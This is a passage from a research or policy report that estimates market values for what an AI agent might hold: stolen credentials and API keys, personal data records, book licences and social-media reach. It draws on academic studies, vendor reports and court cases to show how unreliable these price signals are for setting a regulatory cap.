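They also report that victims in richer countries routinely fetch higher prices, and the Russian market fits that pattern. Its average asking price was $34.22 for a North American profile, $20.29 for a European one and $14.03 for an Asian one. *Malware Finances and Operations*, however, finds no effect of country on Genesis prices. North American profiles did hold more logins than European ones, with an average of 27 against 20, but at the Genesis rate of five cents per service the extra seven would add only 35 cents. The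 number of logins therefore doesn't explain the disagreement, though most of the research supports a country effect.

Cheap supply helps keep prices low. Renting infostealer malware cost $125 to $200 a month in 2022, according to *Malware Finances and Operations*, so infecting one more device adds little to a thief's costs. New accounts can cost more than stolen ones, even though they have no history or contacts. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), a study of a marketplace where agents pay people to do tasks, gives a cost of $12 to $15 for each new account, about twice the $7 median for a stolen one.

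### Keys for AI services

An AI agent usually reaches its underlying model through an API key, a string of characters that a program sends in place of a username and password. The provider bills the key's owner for any use of the key, so a thief can use the service or resell it at the owner's expense. According to Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in*, users often paste these keys into plain-text configuration files for agent software such as OpenClaw, and some infostealers now search those files for keys.

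Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on what keys sell for is poor. It comes from security vendors, and no academic price survey has come to light. TechRadar's *Hackers are selling stolen GenAI accounts on the Dark Web* reports that the security company eSentire found criminals selling over 400 stolen AI-account credentials a day, at a price of $15, but that research is probably from before 2025. Security marketing also cites a figure of about $30 for a stolen OpenAI key, but it isn't clear who collected it or how. None of these sources gives a price for a stolen cloud key, which might let its holder rent computers or open a company's stored files.

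Vendors and the trade press more often report discounts. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* says sellers sometimes offer AI access at 70% to 90% below standard subscription prices. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a site that resold hijacked access to more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the official price. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reproduces a Chinese-language advertisement for access to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at ¥32.9, or about $5.

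These are prices for using a service through a middleman, and they can't be reliably converted into the price of a key. Sellers may charge by the account, the amount of text or the number of requests, as ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* explains. The access is not necessarily stolen. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a service that relied on promotional credits, such as a $100 bonus for new cloud accounts. Some offers are fake, and *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) notes an increase in bogus offers of access to Anthropic's Claude. Providers' terms forbid any resale of keys, according to *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), so there is no lawful second-hand price to compare.

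How much a stolen key can cost its owner depends largely on its spending limit and how soon somebody notices the theft. In cases Unit 42 investigated, thieves connected exposed credentials to a resale service within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges. Okta lists losses of nearly $1 million, $600,000 and $25,000, and the largest may be one of Unit 42's cases. At the discounts Hackread reports, a reseller would sell $1 million worth of usage for $400,000 to $600,000.

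Some providers let customers set a spending limit on each key. If an agent's key stops working after $50 of use in a month, it gives access to at most $50 of service a month at official prices. A regulator could use that figure without consulting a criminal market, but it would cover only the model. Sysdig, a cloud security company, warns that the servers connecting AI systems to a firm's files and databases can give an intruder a way into those too.

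### How quickly a credential loses its value

A stolen password becomes useless for an account as soon as the owner changes it, and a key stops working when the provider revokes it. Until then, it may work perfectly well. What declines gradually is the amount a buyer should pay without knowing whether the login still works. Suppose a working login is worth *v*, and there is a fixed chance *h* each day that the owner will change it. After *t* days, its expected value is

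$$v(1-h)^t$$

Suppose a working login is worth $10, and each day there is a 5% chance that the owner changes the password, which makes the login worthless. Its expected value is $6.98 after a week and $2.15 after 30 days.

Thieves behave as if they expect this decline. Marjanov and Hutchings cite research using Google's internal data in which 20% of attempts to use stolen logins came within 30 minutes, half within seven hours and 70% within a day. Visits to decoy accounts leaked by researchers came more slowly. For accounts leaked on public text-sharing sites, 80% of visits came within 25 days, compared with 40% for those stolen by malware. This evidence is indirect, since it measures how quickly thieves acted and not how long the logins lasted.

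The best recent evidence on whether stolen credentials remain valid covers session tokens, which keep a user logged in and can let a thief skip both the password and the second security check. On 2 August 2026, a criminal channel gave away a collection of logs from 5,871 infected machines. Okta examined the collection and found that 164 of the 561 Anthropic tokens (29%) had not yet expired, compared with 71% of the Microsoft tokens and 94% of the Google tokens. The collection also contained 24 working API keys for AI services.

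Some of the unexpired tokens were probably useless, because a provider or owner can end a session before its token expires. Okta, like the companies that track network access, has security products to sell. Even so, the gap between Anthropic and Google is wide enough that a single price for a session token would make little sense.

A thief with a victim's old email password may still be able to open their shopping account after the email password is changed, because victims often reuse passwords. *Malware Finances and Operations* estimates that a typical victim created a new password for only about one in three services, and that 13% of victims used the same password everywhere.

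Criminals presumably pay less for a login because it might stop working, so their prices would undervalue one that a deployer keeps renewing for its agent. Pricing short-lived tokens can also undervalue access. Many of the tokens in Okta's collection were of a type that usually lasted between a few minutes and an hour, but a longer-lived "refresh" token can be used to get new ones. An inspector who priced only the token an agent held at one moment might record almost no value, even if the agent had had access all year.

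A stolen token can contain personal details that remain usable after the login stops working. Okta found 44,791 tokens of this type, and 17.7% contained a name, email address, phone number or other personal detail in readable form. Criminals and lawful businesses both trade in such details.

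## What does stored data sell for?

An AI agent that works through a company's files may keep names, purchase histories and health details long after the task ends. A home address can't be reset like a password, so it stays useful until the person moves. Prices for such information come from four kinds of trade, which use different units. Data brokers, which collect and sell data about people they don't deal with directly, charge by the record and discount long lists. Commercial data marketplaces charge by the product or the month. AI companies pay for training material by the book or the archive. Criminals sell single records, full identities and whole databases.

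### What researchers paid for soldiers' records

Some of the best evidence comes from people who bought data. For *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on U.S. Military Personnel* (2023), Sherman, Barton and colleagues at Duke University searched the websites of 533 brokers for words such as "military" and "veteran", contacted 12 brokers and bought from three. They then approached the same three through a .asia domain hosted in Singapore to see whether the brokers would treat a foreign customer differently, and all three sold to them again. These purchases provide transaction prices, which are rare in the markets for access and logins.

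| Broker | Web domain | Records | Contents, besides names and contact details | Price per record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | US | 5,000 | Branch of service | $0.20 |
| 3 | US | 5,000 | None (friends and family of personnel) | $0.20 |
| 3 | US | 15,000 | Checkboxes for 15 health conditions | $0.22 |
| 4 | US | 5,000 | None | $0.125 |
| 6 | US | 4,951 | Politics, religion, net worth, credit rating | $0.213 |
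| 3 | .asia | 5,000 | None | $0.32 |
| 4 | .asia | 5,000 | Age, home value, interest in gambling | $0.12 |
| 6 | .asia | 5,048 | Religion, net worth, children's ages | $0.25 |

The team paid a little over $10,000 for 49,999 records, or about 21 cents each. The price had little to do with how sensitive the data was. Broker 3 charged less than two cents more per person for a list with health conditions than for one with contact details, though the health order was three times as large, so a bulk discount may hide part of the difference. Broker 4's second list cost slightly less than its first, even though it had several more fields.

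Broker 7 quoted a price for each extra field, though the team bought nothing from it. Age, political donations, foreign investments and number of children each added half a cent per person. Income added one cent, and a credit rating or an occupation added one and a half. All twelve fields on its list would have added nine cents to a base price of about 21 cents.

The price per record also doesn't show how much of a list is useful. About 86% of the people on the health list had no condition recorded, so the team paid roughly $1.55 for each person with at least one. A regulator would calculate very different unit prices from the same invoice depending on whether they counted records or diagnoses.

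These prices come from brokers willing to sell to a stranger. Two other brokers objected that the team was not a verified company or had no website, and two more wanted a confidentiality agreement before they would describe their data in detail. The three sellers banned resale in their terms, so a buyer who paid 20 cents for a record could not lawfully recover that money by reselling it. No later set of test purchases in comparable detail has been found, and the 2023 prices may be out of date.

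### Bulk discounts

Broker 6 also sent the team a price list for basic records of servicemembers and veterans. The list gave only the price per record, but multiplying that by the quantity shows how steep the discounts were.

| Records | Price per record | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | $0.20 | $500 |
| 5,000 | $0.12 | $600 |
| 50,000 | $0.07 | $3,500 |
| 100,000 | $0.06 | $6,000 |
| 250,000 | $0.04 | $10,000 |
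| 500,000 | $0.02 | $10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.015 | $15,000 |
| 1,500,000 | $0.01 | $15,000 |

A customer who ordered 250,000 records could have had another 250,000 at no extra charge. This makes sense for a broker, who can copy a longer list at almost no cost, but the same pricing would undermine a cap. If each per-record price on the list applied until the next listed quantity, 240,000 records would cost $14,400 and 250,000 would cost $10,000. A deployer whose agent had exceeded a $12,000 cap by collecting 240,000 records could bring it back under the cap by having it collect 10,000 more.

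A law could avoid this by fixing one price per record, but it would then have to choose which row of the table to use. The earlier example valued 50,000 customer records at $500, using an invented price of one cent each. Broker 6 would have asked $3,500 for that many in one list, and 20 separate orders of 2,500 would have cost $10,000.

Broker 10 quoted eight cents for a record with an email address and a mobile number, but its minimum order was $1,000. Somebody who wanted one officer's number would have had to pay for at least 12,500 records.

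The list also didn't include everything a customer might want. The team's last purchase from Broker 6 cost 25 cents a record, about twice the listed price for that quantity, because it included extra fields and covered only certain areas. The listed prices are offers for the simplest product, and a regulator would still need to price the rest.

### Marketplaces that rarely show a price

Companies also buy data such as mobile phone coverage maps, share price feeds and business contact lists through online marketplaces. In *What Is the Price of Data?*, Azcoitia, Iordanou and Laoutaris (2021) collected details of 213,964 products from nine marketplaces and 29 individual sellers. Most were free. Only 4,162 of the 10,772 paid products, about two in five, had a price that was clear to an outsider.

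For products with a price, the median was $1,417 a month for a subscription and $2,176 for a one-off purchase. The most expensive subscription cost $150,000 a month, and the most expensive single purchase cost $500,000, about 230 times the median. These are also asking prices, which may differ from what customers pay. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) notes that sellers may change prices over time and give large companies private discounts.

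Prices also depended on the marketplace. Azcoitia and colleagues matched products in two categories on Amazon's marketplace and a rival, DataRade, and reported that Amazon's median prices were close to four times as high. Their own figures make the gap less clear. Across all subscription products, Amazon's median was $1,927 a month, about 2.6 times DataRade's $750. For financial data, Amazon's median was lower, at $583 against $750.

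What the products offered explains some of the variation in price. Many products under $100 a month were tidied versions of free public data, such as the reports that US companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and their buyers were paying for the tidying. The 33 products that cost more than $30,000 a month all contained very large amounts of data, and sellers promised daily updates for 20 of them. If an agent saved one day's copy of a product that is updated daily, a buyer might not want that copy a month later, so the subscription price would be a poor guide to its value.

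More encouragingly for a regulator, statistical models could reproduce the prices well from a product's description, volume, format and other features (R² above 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match). Some sellers' prices followed a very simple rule, such as about 50 cents for each podcast in the dataset. But no single feature had a straight-line relationship with price across the whole market, and a model trained on asking prices can only predict what a seller would ask.

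### The price of a book

Some companies that train AI models now pay for text. In 2024, HarperCollins reportedly arranged a three-year licence that would pay $2,500 per title to authors who agreed, and the same amount to the publisher. News Corp's deal with OpenAI that year was reportedly worth over $250 million over five years. A regulator could use the title as a unit for pricing, as the HarperCollins deal does. The News Corp deal covers new and archived articles from several newspapers, and there is no obvious way to work out the value of one article from the total.

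The best-known figure for a book is about $3,000, from a lawsuit against the AI company Anthropic. Three authors sued on behalf of a much larger group because Anthropic had downloaded books from pirate websites. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) explains that the judge then in charge held that companies could train models on books they had bought legally, but not on pirated ones. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and the court gave its final approval on 20 July 2026.

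Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that about $1.378 billion was left after lawyers' fees and other costs for the 440,490 books whose authors or publishers had filed a claim, or $3,127 each. Each unclaimed book increased the share for the rest. If all 482,460 books covered by the settlement had been claimed, the share would have been about $2,855. Writer Beware mentions estimates that fewer than 10% of people usually claim in such cases. At 10%, each claimed book would have brought in over $28,000, though the books and what Anthropic had done with them would have been the same.

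The sum also bought Anthropic very little it could use. According to Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), the company must destroy the pirated files, and the authors gave up only their claims about its copying up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over later conduct or over what its models produce. Unlike HarperCollins's $5,000 a title, which paid for permission, Anthropic's $3,000 settled a dispute.

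A price agreed under threat of a lawsuit follows the likely result of a trial. Suppose the authors have a probability *p* of winning damages of *D* per book, and a trial would cost the authors *a* and the company *c* per book. If both sides care only about the average outcome and agree on the odds, they can settle for any amount *S* in this range:

$$pD - a \le S \le pD + c$$

The formula doesn't include the book's value as training material. With hypothetical damages of $10,000 and no trial costs, a 30% chance of winning gives a settlement of $3,000. If a new ruling cuts that chance to 10%, the same book settles for $1,000.

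Copyright law set the possible damages in the real case. US courts can award between $750 and $150,000 for each infringed work, with the top of the range reserved for wilful infringement. For the books on the settlement's list, the total could be anywhere from $362 million to $72 billion. The judge said a verdict of several billion dollars could create a major risk for the authors, because courts have questioned whether such totals are constitutional. Authors whose books had no copyright registration got nothing from the settlement, even if Anthropic had downloaded the books from the same site.

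A publisher's power to charge for an ordinary training licence also depends on whether a court would stop the AI company from training without permission. If companies may train on any book they have bought, the shop price of a copy is a reasonable estimate of what it would cost to replace a pirated one, and that price is closer to $20 than to $3,000.

### Stolen records

SOCRadar's 2026 index, based on listings the company has observed, gives asking prices of $1 to $4 for an email address, phone number or home address, $1 to $6 for a US Social Security number, and $30 to $60 for a scan of a passport or driving licence. Lawful records from data brokers appear to be cheaper. Broker 6 offered a name with its email and home address for between one and 20 cents.

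The difference probably reflects quantity more than legality. The index gives a price for one record, although it also reports that sellers deal in bulk, and the bulk prices in academic research are far lower. Marjanov and Hutchings cite a study of forums from 2004 to 2007 in which a database of millions of email addresses cost $400 to $1,500, a small fraction of a cent per address. They also cite research from 2017 on full identity packages, where the average price was $24 per identity but one of the cheapest offers was $1 for 250, which is 6,000 times less per identity.

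Medical records are the most expensive personal data in SOCRadar's index, at $250 to $310 for a complete record. The company attributes this to records staying useful for fraud and extortion for years, since a medical history, unlike a stolen bank card, can't be replaced. This is plausible, but academic research offers little support for the price. Marjanov and Hutchings found surprisingly few studies documenting widespread trade in medical data, and say that most claims about its value come from news reports and private companies, whose incentives may differ from a researcher's. They leave open whether researchers have overlooked the trade or there is little of it.

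The Duke team bought health information about named soldiers for 22 cents a person. A full medical history sells for more than a thousand times as much, but it is also much more informative than the column of ticked boxes the team bought. A price list could still include both under "health record".

Buyers also risk being sold fakes. Marjanov and Hutchings mention an estimate that 30% of sellers in the lower tier of these markets cheat their customers, and reports of criminals announcing a breach and offering invented data as proof. A buyer who expects to be cheated will pay less, so the price of a stolen record partly reflects distrust of the seller. A record that an agent copied from its deployer's own database would be genuine.

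### Why the same record has two values for one person

The people the data describes rarely take part in these sales. Researchers can ask them what their data is worth, but the answer depends on how the question is framed. Economists distinguish between willingness to accept, which here is the least money someone would take to reveal their data, and willingness to pay, which is the most they would spend to keep it private.

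In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), Acquisti, John and Loewenstein tested the difference on 349 women at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. Each woman received a gift card for answering a short survey. One kind of card was worth $10 and anonymous, while the other was worth $12 but linked the shopper's name to what she bought with it.

Some of the women were given the $10 card and could swap it for the $12 one, in effect selling their purchase data for $2. Others started with the $12 card and could swap it for the $10 one, in effect paying $2 for privacy. Both groups had the same two cards to choose from. If *u* is how satisfied a shopper is with a given amount of money and level of privacy, she should want the anonymous card whenever

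$$u(\$10, \text{anonymous}) > u(\$12, \text{identified})$$

and it should make no difference which card she was holding first. In fact, 52.1% of those who started with the anonymous card kept it, while only 9.7% of those who started with the identified card gave up $2 to become anonymous.

The usual explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Shoppers feel the loss of whichever they start with, privacy or the extra $2. The paper also quotes a different suggestion from the marketing professor Shane Frederick, that people who refuse to sell their privacy are showing that their dignity is not for sale, while those who refuse to pay for it are rejecting the idea that they should have to buy it.

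Shoppers' reluctance to swap a card they already held might explain part of the gap. The researchers kept both bins of cards within reach to make swapping easy, and they note that the gap was large compared with similar studies of ordinary goods. Shoppers who started with neither card fell in between, but the order of the descriptions also affected their choices. When the sheet described the anonymous card first, 42.2% chose it, compared with 26.7% when it came second.

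The experiment shows only whether a shopper valued one kind of record, her future purchases on one card, at more or less than $2, so it doesn't give a price for anyone's data. A better survey might not give one either, because people's answers also change with the news. In one version of the experiment in *Privacy and Information Avoidance*, 40% of participants chose privacy over 50 cents before a scandal, 58% during it, and 46% forty days later.

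A legislator would therefore have to decide who starts with the right to the data, since that can't be settled by measuring the market. If customers have the right, the relevant figure is what an agent's deployer would have to pay them to give it up, and if the deployer has it, the figure is what customers would pay to have the data deleted, which is probably much less.

### Counting the cost instead

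The main official alternative to market prices is to add up what it cost to produce the data. The System of National Accounts is the international rulebook that statistical offices follow to measure an economy. Its 2025 edition counts data as an asset that businesses produce, provided they use it for more than a year. The 2008 edition included the cost of arranging data in a database but left out the cost of acquiring the data itself.

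Firms make most of their data for their own use and never sell it, so there is usually no price to record. Statisticians instead estimate the data's value by adding up the wages of the people who plan, collect, record and organise it, the goods and services these people use, the wear on equipment and software, and a return on the capital invested. This estimate includes the cost of recording a fact, such as a customer's birthday, but assigns no value to the fact itself.

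For a shop, the cost of building a file of 500,000 customers might be $35,000 in wages, $10,000 in outside services and $5,000 for equipment and a return on capital, or $50,000 in total. That total would not change if a broker or criminal posted a new price for the data. These figures are invented, but a real shop could find its own in its payroll and invoices, and an auditor could check them.

The method was designed to measure investment across a whole economy, where an average error matters less than it would to one deployer facing a penalty. It also gives odd results for agents. An agent that copies the shop's finished file spends only a few cents on computing time. A law could charge it the shop's original $50,000 instead, but somebody would have to find out what another organisation spent on the data, perhaps years earlier. If agents make data collection cheaper, the cost-based value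 of each new record will also fall, so a cap fixed in dollars would let an agent hold more records every year.

US Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley, who have since put forward bills on AI agents, introduced a bill in 2019 that would have made companies estimate the value of their users' data. The DASHBOARD Act would have applied to online services with more than 100 million monthly users in the United States. Each would have had to tell its users regularly what data it collected about them and what it thought the data was worth, and report the total value of its user data to the SEC.

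The bill never became law. It would have left the SEC to develop the method of calculation, so it contains no formula to reuse in a cap. The platforms it targeted also earn most of their money from advertising, and their estimates would have depended on what they could do with the data. The same file might be worth far more to a social network than to an agent that schedules deliveries.

### One file, several values

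Suppose an agent holds the names, email addresses and home addresses of 500,000 customers. The table below applies each method that can be adapted to this file. The two personal valuations assume that customers would respond as the shoppers in Pittsburgh did, and count only $2 for each person who would turn down $2 or pay it. These figures illustrate the gap and are not estimates of what the file is worth.

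| Method | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen, as a whole database | $400 to $1,500 for millions of addresses, 2004–2007 | Probably under $1,500 |
| Marketplace product | Median one-off price, whatever the size | $2,176 |
| Broker's list, one order | 500,000 × $0.02 | $10,000 |
| Cost of production | Invented costs of the shop | $50,000 |
| Customers who would pay for privacy | 9.7% of 500,000 × $2 | $97,000 or more |
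| Broker's list, 200 small orders | 500,000 × $0.20 | $100,000 |
| Customers who would refuse to sell | 52.1% of 500,000 × $2 | $521,000 or more |
| Stolen, one record at a time | 500,000 × $1 to $4 | $500,000 to $2 million |

The prices paid for training material such as books don't apply to customer records, which are a different kind of data. They do show that the number of items is a poor guide to price across kinds of data. Anthropic's settlement cost $1.5 billion and covered 482,460 works, slightly fewer than the number of records in this file.

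The broker's $10,000 is perhaps the most sensible market value, since it is a real offer for a similar file of exactly this length. The deployer could also replace the whole file at that price if a regulator made the agent delete it. The other rows are harder to defend. The marketplace median isn't adjusted for the file's size, and the prices for whole stolen databases are almost twenty years old. The highest figure holds only if a thief could sell each of half a million records at the single-record price.

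## What does audience reach sell for?

The audience an AI agent can reach through a social-media account has no single market price, because sellers use "reach" for very different products. Some sell an established account along with its followers. Some sell newly made fake accounts, which start with no audience. Others use fake accounts to supply engagement, meaning likes, views, comments and followers. Advertising buys views from real people but leaves the advertiser with no followers when the campaign ends.

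Much of this trade happens on public websites, unlike the trade in stolen logins. Selling an account isn't inherently illegal, though the large platforms forbid it.

### Established accounts

Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, found 58 websites that sell accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They collected listings from the 11 where outsiders could see which accounts were for sale. Between February and June 2024, these 11 marketplaces advertised 38,253 accounts for a total of just over $64 million. The paper's abstract and the 2025 conference version give a median price of $157, but the paper's conclusion gives $120. The researchers found only 65 posts on six underground markets.

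| Platform | Listings | Median asking price | Median followers claimed | Price per 1,000 followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 4,216 | $14 | 76,050 | $0.18 |
| X | 3,319 | $17 | 3,077 | $5.52 |
| Instagram | 12,658 | $298 | 26,998 | $11.04 |
| YouTube | 9,087 | $759 | 25,700 | $29.53 |
| TikTok | 8,973 | $755 | 20,807 | $36.29 |

The last column divides one median by the other, so it is only a rough guide, especially since only 40% of listings stated a number of followers. A follower on TikTok appears to cost about 200 times as much as one on Facebook. The order of the platforms by price also varies. In an older article for EU DisinfoLab, which researches disinformation, Miguel and Grégoire wrote that Instagram accounts were usually cheaper than those on Facebook and Twitter (now X), but Beluri and colleagues found the reverse.

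A few expensive listings make up most of the total, as they did for network access. The 345 accounts priced above $20,000 are less than 1% of the sample but add up to $38 million, or 59% of the total. Excluding them lowers the mean price from about $1,680 to $690.

The total may also be wrong. Beluri and colleagues say that TikTok had the highest total of the five platforms, at $12.8 million, and Facebook the lowest, at about $146,000. If so, the five together can't exceed about $51 million. They also reproduce a $50 million listing for an account with close to a million followers, although they give the highest price in the sample as $5 million. Such errors affect the medians less.

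There is little evidence of completed sales. *Chameleon Channels* (2025), a study of YouTube accounts that new owners repurpose, counted 25,404 listings on just one of the 11 marketplaces that Beluri and colleagues studied. Sellers there asked for a total of $366.7 million, or about $14,400 per listing, for accounts with a claimed 2.6 billion followers. That asking total is nearly six times what Beluri and colleagues found across all 11 marketplaces. Only 1,590 sales had a disclosed price, and these totaled $1.16 million, or about $730 each.

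A regulator who used the average asking price would be relying on a figure about twenty times the average known sale price. Sixteen listings above $1 million pull up that average, and cheaper accounts presumably sell more often, so buyers probably didn't bargain prices down by 95%. Some sales also happen in private deals or on other forums, where researchers can't see them.

Many of the accounts on offer also show signs of fraud. Beluri and colleagues could follow links to 11,457 of them and collected about 205,000 posts. They used software to group the posts by subject, then read 25 from each group and judged that 16 of the 86 groups contained scams. In this way they counted nearly 18,800 scam posts from 3,769 accounts, about a third of the 11,457. Fake cryptocurrency offers were the largest type. The count is probably too high, because about a quarter of these posts are "engagement bait",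 a category that includes greetings and motivational phrases.

### Newly made fake accounts

Most platforms ask a new user to enter a code sent by text message to a working phone number. Some businesses keep thousands of SIM cards to receive these codes and sell the service, known as SMS verification, to people who want fake accounts. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index tracks the price of a verification and how many each vendor has in stock. The index records daily prices for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms, according to the accompanying paper in *Science*, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025).

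The Cambridge team identified 17 vendors and concentrated on the ten whose websites had the most visitors. beSpacific's *The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index* quotes the team's criteria for choosing five of these for the price index. Software had to be able to collect their prices and stock freely, and their verifications had to be similar in quality to other vendors'. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* says the index uses four vendors at any one time and keeps others in reserve. No price series for network access or stolen logins has such a regular and open method, though the Cambridge figures are also asking prices.

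Over the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The university attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM card costs and photo identification rules. Prices also vary by platform, with global averages of $0.08 for Meta, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

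The team also looked at prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the team found no link between prices and elections on Facebook or Instagram. It suggests this is because Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so anyone trying to influence voters needs local ones. A Facebook account registered in one country can post about an election in another. This explanation is plausible, but the prices alone can't show who was buying. The rise is also small compared with the difference between countries, since 15% of WhatsApp's global average is about 15 cents.

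A cheap verification may not work. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% of the time with another. If providers don't refund failed attempts, a successful verification costs, on average, the price per attempt divided by the success rate. At 26 cents an attempt, that is $1.24 with the first provider and less than 29 cents with the second.

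The price depends partly on how vendors recover their costs. Anton Dek, one of the study's leaders, says a single SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. Vendors recover the card's cost from verifications for popular apps and make their profit on the rest. An account on an obscure platform can be cheap because buyers of Facebook accounts have already paid for the SIM card.

A finished account can cost less than the average verification. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) compared three markets and found average prices from under one euro cent for an Instagram account to about 71 cents for one on VKontakte, a Russian social network. Cambridge's global average for verifying an Instagram account is about 10 US cents, but people who make accounts in bulk can presumably verify them in whichever country is cheapest. The study of a marketplace where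 agents hire people, mentioned earlier, put the cost of a new account at $12 to $15, more than a thousand times the average Instagram price above.

None of these figures is a price for an audience. A new account has no followers, and its price mostly depends on how hard the platform and the phone company make registration.

### Likes, views and comments

*Social Media Manipulation for Sale* is the latest in a series of experiments by the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research group in Riga. Between September and November 2025, its researchers set up 28 accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts and bought fake engagement for them. They report spending €252 and receiving 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views, or about €2.50 per 1,000 interactions. The report's summary also lists €252 as the cost of a separate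 test with advertisements, so one of the two totals may be a mistake.

In earlier rounds, €300 bought 54,000 interactions, according to Euromaidan Press' *NATO CoE's experiment*, and then 337,768, according to AP's *Social media manipulation affects even US senators*. The cost per 1,000 interactions therefore fell from €5.56 to €0.89, then rose to about €2.50. These changes may reflect what the researchers bought more than changes in the market. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which about €10 bought either 90,000 views or 200 comments on a typical post, so a comment cost 450 times as much as a view.

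The researchers then checked how much of the engagement lasted.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Engagement still visible after four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 83% or 68% |

The report gives both figures for TikTok, one in its text and the other in a table. On average, the platforms removed 50.4% of the fake accounts, up from about 13% in 2024. Removing an account doesn't always remove its engagement. VKontakte deleted nearly all the accounts, but most of their engagement stayed visible. On Bluesky, all of the engagement stayed visible. An inspector who relied on the displayed totals would count activity from deleted accounts.

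Buyers can also receive more or less than they ordered. When the researchers bought comments for their advertisements, Instagram posts received an average of 340% of the order within three days and TikTok posts received none.

According to Euromaidan Press, an earlier experiment found that fake engagement costs more on platforms that fight manipulation better, because sellers have to replace the accounts those platforms remove. This fits the 2025 results, in which X removed the largest share of fake engagement and a standard basket of likes, comments, views and followers cost the most there. If a cap used these prices, better enforcement on a platform would raise the official value of fake followers there just as they became more likely to disappear.

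### Paying for a real audience

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also bought advertisements on five platforms. They used fake accounts, but the platforms distributed the advertisements as they would for any customer. The advertisements cost €130 and received 206,234 views and 200 likes, or about €0.63 per 1,000 views. Fake views on X cost about a tenth of that, at €10 for 156,000. The advertising price is an average from one small test that didn't target a particular audience. A business that wanted to reach surgeons in Toronto would presumably pay far more.

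What companies pay account owners for sponsored posts would be a better guide to what a following can earn, but no survey of those rates comparable to the other studies here has come to light. The listings that Beluri and colleagues collected give a hint. Sellers stated a monthly income in 164 of them, ranging from $1 to $922 with a median of $136, and some sellers on these marketplaces said that buyers could earn money from promotional posts. However, few sellers stated any income, and they had a reason to exaggerate.

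A cap on holdings is hard to apply to advertising. An agent with a payment card and permission to advertise can reach 100,000 people without any followers. The cap could include the money available on the card, but the agent's audience reach would be zero if it were measured by followers.

### Why followers don't have a standard price

An account's follower count includes fake accounts and people who no longer use the platform. If a seller asks $1,000 for an account with 100,000 followers, of whom 20,000 are real and still active, the price is one cent per listed follower but five cents per person who might see a post.

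The follower counts that sellers state are hard to rely on. Instagram listings that stated a count had a median of 26,998 followers, but when Beluri and colleagues took counts from Instagram itself for the accounts they could identify, the median was 8,362. For YouTube, the medians were 25,700 and 8,460. These figures cover different sets of listings, so the gap doesn't prove that sellers lied. The researchers' median for TikTok was one follower, which looks like a problem with the data.

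*Chameleon Channels* finds that the asking price per 1,000 subscribers also varies widely by account category. In some categories the median is well above $16.52, the price earlier research found for 1,000 bought subscribers. Humour and memes was the largest category in Beluri and colleagues' sample, with 5,056 accounts. A large audience that follows an account for jokes may have little interest in accounting software.

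A buyer also can't be sure of keeping the followers' trust. People may follow an account because they like the person who writes it, and they can leave when somebody else takes over. Miguel and Grégoire add that buyers usually don't know where an account came from or how it gained its audience, which should make them pay less. An agent that runs a shop's own account has neither problem. The account still belongs to the shop its followers chose, so a resale price could understate how many followers will listen.

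Finally, the platform can close an account that somebody sells. When Beluri and colleagues checked the 11,457 accounts they could identify, 19.7% were no longer available. The share was 48% on TikTok and 46% on Instagram, but about 5% on YouTube and Facebook. They count all of these as successes for the platforms, but some owners may have deleted or renamed their accounts, and an account renamed by its buyer would also appear unavailable.

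A buyer should pay less for an account that may disappear, as with a stolen login that may stop working. At these rates, an account otherwise worth $1,000 would be worth $520 on average on TikTok and $950 on YouTube. This discount shouldn't apply to an agent that uses its deployer's account with permission, because it hasn't broken the rule against sales.

### PhoneDog v. Kravitz

An American court case tested whether a standard value per follower could withstand a challenge. Noah Kravitz reviewed mobile phones for the website PhoneDog and tweeted as @PhoneDog_Noah. When he left in October 2010, PhoneDog asked him to give up the account. He renamed it @noahkravitz, continued using it and kept its roughly 17,000 followers. PhoneDog sued him in July 2011.

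The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2011) sets out how PhoneDog calculated its losses:

$$17{,}000 \text{ followers} \times \$2.50 \text{ a month} \times 8 \text{ months} = \$340{,}000$$

PhoneDog said the $2.50 came from "industry standards". The Digital Media Law Project points out that the company neither defined these standards nor gave any other support for the figure.

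The federal court could hear this kind of dispute only if more than $75,000 was at stake. According to the project's case summary, *PhoneDog, LLC v. Kravitz* (2012), Kravitz argued that the amount could not exceed $8,000, citing websites that estimated the value of Twitter accounts. That is at most 47 cents for each of the 17,000 followers, while PhoneDog was asking for $20 per follower for the first eight months.

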